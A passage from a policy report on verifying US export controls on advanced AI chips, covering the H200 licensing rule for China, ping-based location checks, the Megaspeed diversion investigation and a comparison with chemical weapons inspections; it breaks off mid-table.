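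Sampling is more practical there. A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 eight-chip servers, and a prohibited customer just over the limit would occupy about 95 of them. If the visitor picked 60 servers at random and identified the user of each, the chance of finding at least one of the 95 would be about 37 percent. To reach 95 percent, the visitor would need to check about 390 servers, which is manageable because an operator's software can list the account on each server in seconds. But the sample covers only one moment, and a customer who knows the date of the visit can stop work for the day. The visitor should therefore also request records for randomly chosen dates in the past months.

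Tracing the account to the real customer is harder. Suppose the account belongs to a cloud reseller in Singapore that rents 1,000 chips and sublets them to others. The operator may not know who those customers are. The rule covers indirect access, so the visitor has to check the reseller's records. If those are in another country, the visitor would also have to persuade that country's government to allow access. The final customer may turn out to be a newly formed company whose owner is a nominee.

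Bank payments, interviews with the reseller and earlier customer reports would help more here than another look at the data hall. An inspector could compare the earlier reports with the present records to see which customers had left shortly before the visit. The 2024 program would have collected such reports every six months.

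## Nvidia chips for China, with testing before shipment

Under a rule of January 15, 2026, BIS reviews applications to sell advanced chips to China case by case if the chips are below certain limits and the exporter files certifications. It previously reviewed these applications with a presumption of denial. Almost all the evidence BIS requires dates from before the chips leave the United States.

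### Which chips, and how many

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, often limits how fast the chip can run a large AI model. Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X, from Nvidia's competitor AMD, barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The exporter must also report how fast the chips can exchange data with each other, which matters for building large clusters, but BIS set no limit on that speed.

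The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China and Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States first and pay a 25 percent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Every licensed chip therefore passes through the United States, where an American laboratory could test it before export.

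Shipments of each model to China are capped at half of that model's US shipments since its launch. BIS can check compliance from sales records and export filings without going to China. One weakness is that a chip sold to an American customer and then smuggled to China raises the legal quota instead of counting against it.

### What the laboratory checks

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. BIS requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party beyond its fee. The exporter chooses the laboratory, so the laboratory has some reason to please the exporter, but BIS can withdraw the laboratory's qualification at any time.

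The laboratory may choose a representative sample from each batch instead of testing every chip, and BIS sets no minimum sample size. If 1 percent of a large batch were over the limit, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one such chip.

The test shows what a chip can do, which is necessary for enforcing a performance limit. It does not show where the chip is, who controls it, who uses it or what work it does. Testing could help establish location if the laboratory also recorded each chip's serial number and the public half of its cryptographic key, which BIS does not ask for. With those records, inspectors in China could check the machines in front of them against an American list instead of the buyer's own.

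### What the buyer has to promise

The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site and how the buyer will screen its customers. It must also submit a list of intended remote users. Most of this information has to come from the buyer.

A list of remote users helps with vetting because BIS can compare the names with its blacklists and with intelligence. But the list covers only the users intended at the time of the application, and BIS did not require updates. Operators in the 2024 data center program would have had to report their customers' use every six months.

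BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, "using any methods it deems appropriate". This is broad enough to include a visit, but the rule contains no procedure for visits in China and does not require the buyer to accept one. BIS has this discretion under American law, but the Chinese ministry can still refuse an end-use check. BIS may have added stronger terms to individual licenses.

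| Question | Evidence required before shipment | Evidence required after arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chips there? | Description of the site's physical security | None |
| Who controls them? | Names of the parties, and confirmation that none is prohibited | None |
| Who uses them? | Screening procedures and list of intended remote users | None |
| What do they compute? | Confirmation that the chips are not for military or weapons use | None |

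BIS can ask for more in each case, but the rule does not entitle it to an inventory, a usage log or a new customer list once the chips are in China.

### Nvidia's objection and the first licenses

Many in Congress criticized the sales from the start. At a House hearing that week, lawmakers and expert witnesses warned that wider access to American chips could help China's AI and military ambitions, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

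The first known dispute over the conditions was between the US government and Nvidia. In February, Freifeld (2026) of Reuters reported that the government was willing to let ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, buy H200s, but that Nvidia had not accepted the customer-screening requirement as drafted. Nvidia said it was only an intermediary between the government and the buyers. Nvidia had a point, because a chip designer cannot see who logs in to a ByteDance server. But if the exporter does not vouch for the buyer's customers and BIS has no right to visit, only the buyer is left to check them.

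Officials also considered limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 chips, with AMD's MI325 counting toward the total, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Unlike the 50 percent limit, this cap would have restricted the size of any one company's cluster.

By May 11, BIS had approved more than 879,000 chips under 21 license applications, according to *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı*, a Turkish report by Anadolu Ajansı on records that Congress released in November. Companies had asked for 3.4 million. Alibaba asked for 948,950 and got 75,000, while Tencent and its subsidiaries asked for 150,000 and got them all. Officials must therefore have dropped the 75,000-chip cap, raised it for Tencent, or applied it separately to Tencent's subsidiaries.

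Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received approvals and are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved them. The list is separate from BIS's definition of a military end user, so a listed company is not automatically barred. Promises of civilian use most need checking at these companies, but their computing services have so many customers that a visiting inspector would struggle to check them.

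Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to release the records, which are usually confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history. Outsiders can now see how many chips each company wanted and got, which helps them judge the program. But a Chinese company asked for its customer list now has reason to fear that an American politician will publish it.

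### Approved buyers with empty offices

In November, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble H200 servers, although the company's office was empty and it had ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted firm (summarized in Times of AI, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, the newspaper's investigation covered two approved companies with empty offices and unknown addresses, and found ties to sanctioned Chinese military suppliers.

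An official would need no technical training or access to a data hall to discover an empty office on a visit before approval. An empty office would not prove diversion, because a company may do its work somewhere other than its registered address. A server assembler needs checking more than most buyers do, because it handles chips meant for other companies and could divert some before the final customer counts them.

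Haste may be part of the explanation. The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. A check in China can take 60 days even when the ministry cooperates.

A shortage of inspectors is a less convincing explanation. Reuters reported that Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and BIS approved 174 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024. BIS could have visited every site within its usual number of checks, even if each buyer had several sites, as long as the ministry agreed.

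### Beijing holds the chips back

The Chinese government limited the sales more than the American conditions did. The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say* reported that in January it asked some technology companies to pause their H200 orders while regulators decided how many Chinese chips each company must buy with its H200s. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in mid-July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China.

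ByteDance and Tencent received their first Nvidia H200 chips in August under Chinese import licenses, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Most of the chips that Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that the companies had to keep these chips in Hong Kong, which cannot supply enough power to run them.

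By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Running them all would take about 420 megawatts before cooling. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter ended October 25.

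These figures are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 stored chips in that quarter, the average price would have been $4,000, a small fraction of what an H200 normally costs. Perhaps Nvidia had shipped many of the chips without yet recording a sale, or the estimate of the stockpile was too high. An up-to-date inventory would resolve this, but BIS did not require buyers to keep one for the agency.

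The stockpile gives inspectors a good opportunity, because chips can't be misused while they are still in their boxes. BIS has an officer in Hong Kong who could record serial numbers now, before the chips spread among many data centers. But boxes are also easy to swap or remove, as the alleged fake servers in the Super Micro case suggest.

There are no publicly known visits to check licensed H200s. Few of the chips seem to have reached mainland data centers, so the lack of reported diversion from licensed buyers is weak evidence that the license conditions work.

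### How a signal can show where a chip is

Some lawmakers and researchers want the chips themselves to provide evidence of their location, which would not require an inspector to enter the country. The leading method is a "ping", in which a server at a known location, called a landmark, exchanges messages with the chip:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
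3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.

The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The delay then sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber and 300 in a vacuum. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed, in case the signal traveled partly by radio. If a chip responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, round trip, it can be at most 900 kilometers away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to respond.

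A quick answer can prove that a chip is near the landmark, because a smuggler can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Delay proves very little, since a congested network or an indirect route may have caused it. Using several landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be. The main way to fake a quick answer is to extract the chip's secret key and put it on a device near the landmark, so the method depends on how well the chip protects its key.

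*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compared location checks by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It concluded that the best approach is a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up on leads. It found pings more robust than inspections by mail or video, and cheaper than physical visits as the number of chips grows. But it also found that ping systems have serious shortcomings that policymakers have given too little attention.

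Pings are best suited to finding chips that have left a third country such as Malaysia, and are much less useful for chips licensed for China. Each additional millisecond in the round trip corresponds to about 100 kilometers of fiber, roughly the distance from Shenzhen to Guangzhou. If someone moved a chip from an approved data center in one city to a military laboratory in the other, ordinary network delays could hide the change. Even this precision would require landmarks inside China, which Beijing would have to allow. Pings also do not reveal who is using a chip, and chips that are switched off, such as the H200s stored in Hong Kong, do not respond.

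### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would make some form of location check compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer who disclaims legal expertise, quotes its main provisions:

- Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go to foreign countries. It must show as reliably as practicable whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern".
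- Within the same year, the department must issue a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering.
- The department must assess stronger mechanisms within two years, and may then require them within another two.

Instead of a ping, the department could choose another mechanism, such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Rehman objects that the bill does not require audits to be random or at short notice, so a buyer could prepare. Even if Congress orders Nvidia to arrange audits in China, it cannot order the Chinese ministry to admit the auditors. The bill mainly targets chips that reach a destination of concern illegally, so it would do less to detect misuse of chips licensed to go there.

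Sponsors argue that the United States should not export such chips unless it is confident about where they will end up. The House Foreign Affairs Committee quotes Mast as saying that exporters need to know the chips do not reach the Chinese military. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

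Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The group probably includes the Chip Security Act.

At a Senate hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone. He did not say how many smuggled chips the technology had found.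 Fleet Intelligence appears to be the monitoring software that Nvidia announced in December 2025, which data center operators could choose to install. Honest operators can use such software to show that their chips are where they should be, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

### The Chinese objection

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to enter or control a device. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking and said American experts considered tracking and remote shutdown mature technologies. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a remote way to access or control them. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor.

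A ping does not need such a backdoor. The landmark records which chip answered and how long the reply took, and has no access to the customer's data or programs. The security case for pings is strong on this narrow point, and a working system could expose chip smuggling in countries where no inspector would be present.

But a government that distrusts the United States has reasons to object even to a ping that does only what it is supposed to do. A record of which chips respond, and roughly where they are, would show Washington how China's computing power is distributed. The data center would also be running security software written by an American company, and a later update could add new functions. The Chip Security Act would add to this fear because it provides for stronger mechanisms after the first ones. A host can watch a visiting inspector and make them leave, but it is much harder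 to be sure what a chip's software will do in the future.

Some design choices could reduce these risks. Nvidia could publish the code that answers the pings, and the data center's operator could route the pings through a gateway that blocks all other messages to the landmark. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Beijing would be unlikely to consider such a body neutral, so a system for chips in China would probably need landmarks run by an organization that both governments accept. The Chinese government has little reason to negotiate such an arrangement while it is trying to reduce its companies' dependence on American chips.

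## Megaspeed, what site visits saw and missed

The best evidence so far of what inspectors can learn at an AI data center comes from the case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centers, most of them in Malaysia and some in Indonesia. Until around March 2023 it was called 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to state-backed investors. Within three years of the name change, it had become the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's staff visited its sites, US officials made an end-use check, and journalists obtained customs records that outsiders can compare with what the visitors saw.

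None of these sites is in a rival state, and the visits were not made to enforce a permit like the one for H200s. In 2025, most buyers in Malaysia needed no license for advanced chips, but a company with a Chinese parent did. US investigators therefore asked whether Megaspeed had sent chips to China and whether it was in practice a Chinese company. If it was, it could have broken the rules even if all its chips stayed in Malaysia.

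### Imports and inspections side by side

Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) recounts Bloomberg's analysis of the customs records, published in December 2025. The records are from Malaysia and Indonesia and run from Megaspeed's launch in 2023 to November 2025. More than half of the imports were Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200 and which President Trump has said he will not approve for China.

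| | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia hardware imported | At least $4.6 billion | Customs records |
| Chips in that hardware | About 136,000 | Customs records |
| Blackwell chips among them | More than 68,000 | Customs records |
| Blackwell chips in the data centers | A few thousand | Nvidia's visits |
| Blackwell chips in warehouses | Not disclosed | Nvidia's visits |

The import figures work out to about $34,000 per chip, a plausible price for chips sold inside complete servers, so the count is probably not wildly wrong. It could still be too high if Megaspeed moved servers from Malaysia to Indonesia, because both countries' records might include them. The dates of Nvidia's visits are not public, and some chips may have arrived after the visitors left. But most of the Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report. If the visitors saw 5,000 of them, at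 least 63,000 were outside the data centers.

One innocent explanation is that Megaspeed hurried to buy before a deadline and ended up with more chips than it could install. It completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. Blackwell chips for data centers draw about 1,000 watts each, so 68,000 of them need roughly 68 megawatts before cooling, and renting that much capacity takes time. On the other hand, chips lose value quickly, so leaving billions of dollars' worth of them in storage for half a year is expensive.

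The gap therefore shows that Megaspeed had not installed most of its Blackwell chips at the sites Nvidia visited, but not where the chips were. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, is similarly cautious, writing that Bloomberg's reporting "insinuates" a shortfall of tens of thousands of chips in the Malaysian data centers.

### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. In mid-November 2025, it said its visits had confirmed that the chips "are where they are supposed to be". An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official declined to say whether the number in storage matched the number missing from the data centers.

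That number would have settled much of the matter. A warehouse is in some respects easier to inspect than a data center, because the chips are not in use and so no customer's work is at risk. But a visitor learns little from seeing pallets of boxes unless someone opens a sample, reads the serial numbers and compares the total with the shipping records. Nvidia may have done all of this, but without a total, outsiders cannot tell whether it did a full count or only looked at the boxes.

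Nvidia's claim became slightly weaker in mid-December, when the company said it had identified "substantially" all the products sent to Megaspeed and would visit again. If that meant 99 percent, about 1,360 chips would be unaccounted for, more than enough to exceed the limit in the November 2026 remote access rule.

The visits also covered only the sites that Nvidia knew about. The list of data centers Nvidia gave Washington differed from what Megaspeed had said publicly and had told others in private. A 2024 Chinese-language investor presentation mentioned a very large cluster "in a specific area" without naming the place. Investigators then found a Chinese company with the same branding that had advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai to work on restricted Nvidia chips. This is a good reason to look for an undeclared site but weak evidence that one exists, because the presentation could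 be exaggerated and a shared brand does not show who owns the machines.

### The American check of June 2025

According to a joint statement of November 16, 2026 (US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials made an in-person end-use check "at Megaspeed" and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

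US authorities had apparently sought Megaspeed-related records even earlier. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that the request came in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*.

On either chronology, the suspicion came before the visit. The departments did not give the address of the check, the number of chips the agents counted or the rating they gave. Singaporean police took part, so the check probably happened in Singapore, but the data centers are in Malaysia and Indonesia. A reporter for The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found only two employees at the Singapore office on a weekday. Agents could have questioned the chief executive and read company records there, but they could not have counted tens of thousands of chips. Megaspeed says it has cooperated with BIS "inspections", so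 there may have been other checks.

The interview is relevant to who controlled Megaspeed, which is difficult to determine from documents alone. *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026) reports that Alice Huang left in November 2023, on the day two other people became directors. Megaspeed says she officially left on August 30, 2025, and the US agents interviewed her as chief executive two months before that. Perhaps she gave up only her board seat in 2023. *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Singapore's police later warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role.

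### Why chips kept arriving after Nvidia stopped selling

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the customs records show another batch of Blackwell chips arriving that November. These were most likely late deliveries, since Megaspeed had placed most of its orders by mid-May. Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and server makers, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains. A server maker that already had the chips could build the servers and deliver them months later. Another possibility is a transfer between two of Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, which would also appear in customs records as an import.

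The joint statement does not mention the November batch, so a supplier may have ignored the stop. Either way, Nvidia's "no sell" list was a weak safeguard because it did not reliably bind the companies that delivered the servers. According to The New York Times, most of an early purchase of nearly $2 billion came from the US branch of a Chinese company that Washington had already sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military.

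The stop also affects how to read Nvidia's public statements in November and December 2025. When Nvidia said that the chips were where they should be, it had stopped selling to the company about five months earlier. A careful seller can refuse to supply a customer under investigation without believing it guilty.

### What is alleged and what is established

Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed by December 1, 2026, and no court filings were public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. No public authority has established that the company sent chips to China.

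BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. BIS did not say that any diversion had happened. Significant risk is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, so BIS can act while the facts are uncertain. Even so, the listing came seventeen months after the check. It restricts what Megaspeed can buy but does not help locate the chips the company already has.

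Singapore police investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed those offenses. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Singapore asked Washington for help in September 2025 and later said it had received "limited information or assistance", according to a Washington Post report that Public Trust Tracker summarizes. If so, the two governments were looking into the same company without fully sharing what they knew. The company's office was in one country, most of its chips were in another, and the sales records were in the United States, so no single inspector was well placed to examine all three.

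The most damaging allegation comes from Indonesia. Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, reported that police had searched the local subsidiary earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. According to an unnamed senior official, they found racks that nobody seemed to have unpacked, and no AI chips. The official said investigators believed that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had gone to Indonesia and much of it then to China, possibly by private jet. Yunizar (2026), in *Kapolri Suyudi Akui Ada Permintaan FBI, tapi Tepis Kabar Penggeledahan Kantor Megaspeed*, reported that Indonesia's police chief said the next day that the FBI had requested a search but that none had taken place.

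The account of the search is weak evidence because its source is anonymous and the police chief has denied it on the record. Even if the search happened, it matters where. The subsidiary works out of another company's office in a Jakarta tower and rents space in a data center 45 kilometers away. Racks without chips would be unremarkable in the office but much more suspicious in the data center. It is also hard to believe that a private jet carried most of the hardware. An eight-chip Blackwell server weighs around 140 kilograms, so 60,000 chips would weigh about 1,000 tonnes as complete servers and need hundreds of flights. A few jets could still have carried a smaller but valuable shipment.

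### The seller as inspector

Sellers do have advantages as inspectors. Nvidia knows its own products, can make access a condition of business, and does not need a treaty to visit a customer. It says it makes routine site checks worldwide, while BIS has few officers abroad. TrendForce, citing The Information, reports that in late 2024 Nvidia asked the server makers Super Micro and Dell to audit their customers in Southeast Asia.

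But a seller that finds diversion may lose a large customer and encourage Congress to restrict its sales further. Server makers have the same conflict of interest if the seller delegates the work to them, because they earn money from the same sales. Nvidia had asked two companies to do the auditing, and the Justice Department later charged people linked to one of them, Super Micro. Epoch AI estimates that the chips they allegedly diverted were worth $2.5 billion.

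There are also more specific reasons to doubt Nvidia's independence in the Megaspeed case. News organizations reported in November 2026 that Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia at the time of the visits, had had an affair with Alice Huang. No public evidence shows that this influenced what Nvidia's visitors recorded, but an outside auditor with such a tie to the client would have to withdraw. The New York Times also reported, citing an unnamed official, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the BIS investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. The investigators declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". A company whose records are under review may reasonably want to talk to investigators, but it is harder to treat that company as a neutral witness.

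Megaspeed has since hired a US law firm to inventory all its chips and review its compliance. The firm will presumably be more careful than a sales team and has its own reputation to protect, but Megaspeed is paying it. The inventory would be most useful if BIS could compare it with the server makers' shipping records and test a sample itself.

### What the visitors could not settle

The need for such an inventory in late 2026 points to a basic weakness of the earlier visits. There was no public list of the chips Megaspeed should have had, by serial number and location. Nvidia gave US officials some inventory details, but outsiders had only the customs totals. Megaspeed did not have to file the regular inventories that BIS had planned for its 2024 program, so even a careful count of one hall could not show whether the company as a whole was missing chips.

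Megaspeed also rents space in other companies' buildings, so it can end a lease and move its servers elsewhere. If inspectors visit two sites a week apart and only count machines, they could count the same servers twice. To avoid this, they would have to record serial numbers or visit all the sites on the same day. A half-empty hall is also ambiguous, because the missing servers may have moved to a better building or out of the country.

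Even if the visitors had found every chip in place, they would have learned little about who benefited from the chips. At many of its sites, Megaspeed leased Nvidia capacity over a network to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Nvidia said the services were permitted. The remote access rule did not yet exist, so an inspector who saw Alibaba using thousands of Blackwell chips in 2025 would have found nothing illegal in the remote use itself.

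This lawful route also weakens the case for assuming that Megaspeed smuggled its chips, since a Chinese customer could rent them in Malaysia without breaking US law. But renting would not suit some Chinese buyers, who want to control the machines themselves, or the Chinese military, which would be very unlikely to send its data to a commercial operator abroad. The November rule closes much of this route, which may increase demand for smuggled chips.

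### Cases in which the chips left after an inspection

Tom's Hardware reports that US authorities have uncovered schemes in which companies removed chips from servers after an inspection. It also reports an unproven accusation that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia that passed audits before the chips were moved elsewhere. An accurate inspection report may be misleading a month later if the chips have since been removed. Only another check can reveal the removal, so the frequency of visits matters as well as their quality.

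### How investigators found other smugglers

Commerce and Justice said in their joint statement that prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration for allegedly smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. Published accounts of these and similar cases rely mostly on documents and messages.

Fortune (2026) describes a prosecution in which a New York marketing executive allegedly drafted a pitch for partners who could help move Nvidia chips to China. The executive's business partner allegedly replied within half an hour, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA". Both messages are in the court records. The Wire China describes another case, in which the compliance team at the server maker Lenovo asked a buyer named Hsu about the end user. Hsu said the chips were for an end user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen.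 The shipment went from North Carolina to Hong Kong by way of New York and Singapore.

Trade records can reveal diversion without a criminal case. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, far less than Megaspeed's imports, but C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the available documents. It also found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, whereas Nvidia said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Both could be right if the ties do not involve registered shares.

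Officials can be less certain than such lists suggest. Fortune (2025) reported that when Singapore investigated a suspected server fraud in early 2025, Minister K. Shanmugam said only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips". A server's shipping document does not always identify the chips inside.

These cases do not prove that visits are useless. Prosecutors choose cases they can prove in court, which favors those with incriminating messages. A visit that supplied the first lead may also never appear in the charges, and a visit can deter a buyer who would otherwise resell the chips. Still, the known cases suggest that inspectors should start with the paper trail and use the visit to check it, as BIS apparently did with Megaspeed.

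### If the data centers were in China

This approach would be harder to use in China. The alarm about Megaspeed came partly from customs records, which exist because the chips crossed a border into Malaysia or Indonesia. If a licensed buyer in Shanghai moved H200s to a military laboratory in another Chinese city, the move would create no customs record. Chinese leases, company accounts and electricity bills might reveal it, but US investigators would have little power to obtain them.

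Inspectors in China would also get less help from local authorities. Singapore's police joined the June 2025 check and its government continued its own investigation, but Chinese police would be unlikely to help American agents question a Chinese executive about supplying the Chinese state.

At a licensed site in China, BIS would start with the details in the license application. It had less information about Megaspeed, which bought its chips through several suppliers and kept them in several countries. BIS could also require an inventory by serial number as a condition of each license. If the buyer had a single data center and no warehouse, a full count might take a few days, and any missing chips would be much harder to explain.

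## Chemical plant inspections, who is inspected, how often and with what access

American officials who want to inspect a site abroad usually have to ask the host state each time, but the 193 states in the Chemical Weapons Convention have agreed in advance to admit inspectors from the OPCW. The treaty, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but permits industrial chemistry, and the same plant can make pesticides or poison gas. Its inspectors therefore have much the same problem as BIS. Most of what follows comes from the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty's inspection rules.

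### Three schedules and a fourth class

The Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. Schedule 2 includes chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make some inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a choking gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

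A fourth class, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of almost any other carbon compound. Their products may be harmless, but some of the plants could switch to making dangerous ones. The Convention sets a lower declaration threshold for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, because mustard gas and many nerve agents contain at least one of these elements.

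| Class | A site must declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nearly any amount (research and medical laboratories are exempt below 100 grams a year) | Same |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes |
| Other facilities | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

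For Schedule 2, the thresholds apply to plants that make, process or consume a chemical, so inspectors can visit a factory that buys the chemical but doesn't make it. For Schedule 3 and the fourth class, the thresholds apply only to production.

Plants report to a national authority, a government office that each state sets up, which reports to the OPCW. Annual declarations of past activity are due within 90 days of the year's end. Plans for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are due 60 days before the year begins, and a state must declare any later addition at least five days before the work starts. For each Schedule 2 chemical, the plant reports its production capacity, the amounts it made, used, imported and exported, the countries it exported to, and the chemical's purpose. OPCW inspectors therefore arrive with a recent account of what they should find, which outsiders never had for Megaspeed's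 chips.

The declarations are far from perfect. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) recorded that 76 of 102 states submitted their accounts of past activity on time. States also report their trade in scheduled chemicals, so the OPCW can compare the exporter's figure with the importer's. Of 807 large transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in 2023, 567 (70 percent) showed a discrepancy. Most of these probably have innocent explanations, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. But with so many discrepancies, the comparison alone cannot identify a diverted shipment.

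### Notice, length and the choice of site

The rules are strictest for the most dangerous chemicals. The OPCW's official treaty text, the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, sets the limits for Schedule 3 and the fourth class.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 24 hours (72 for a first visit) | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
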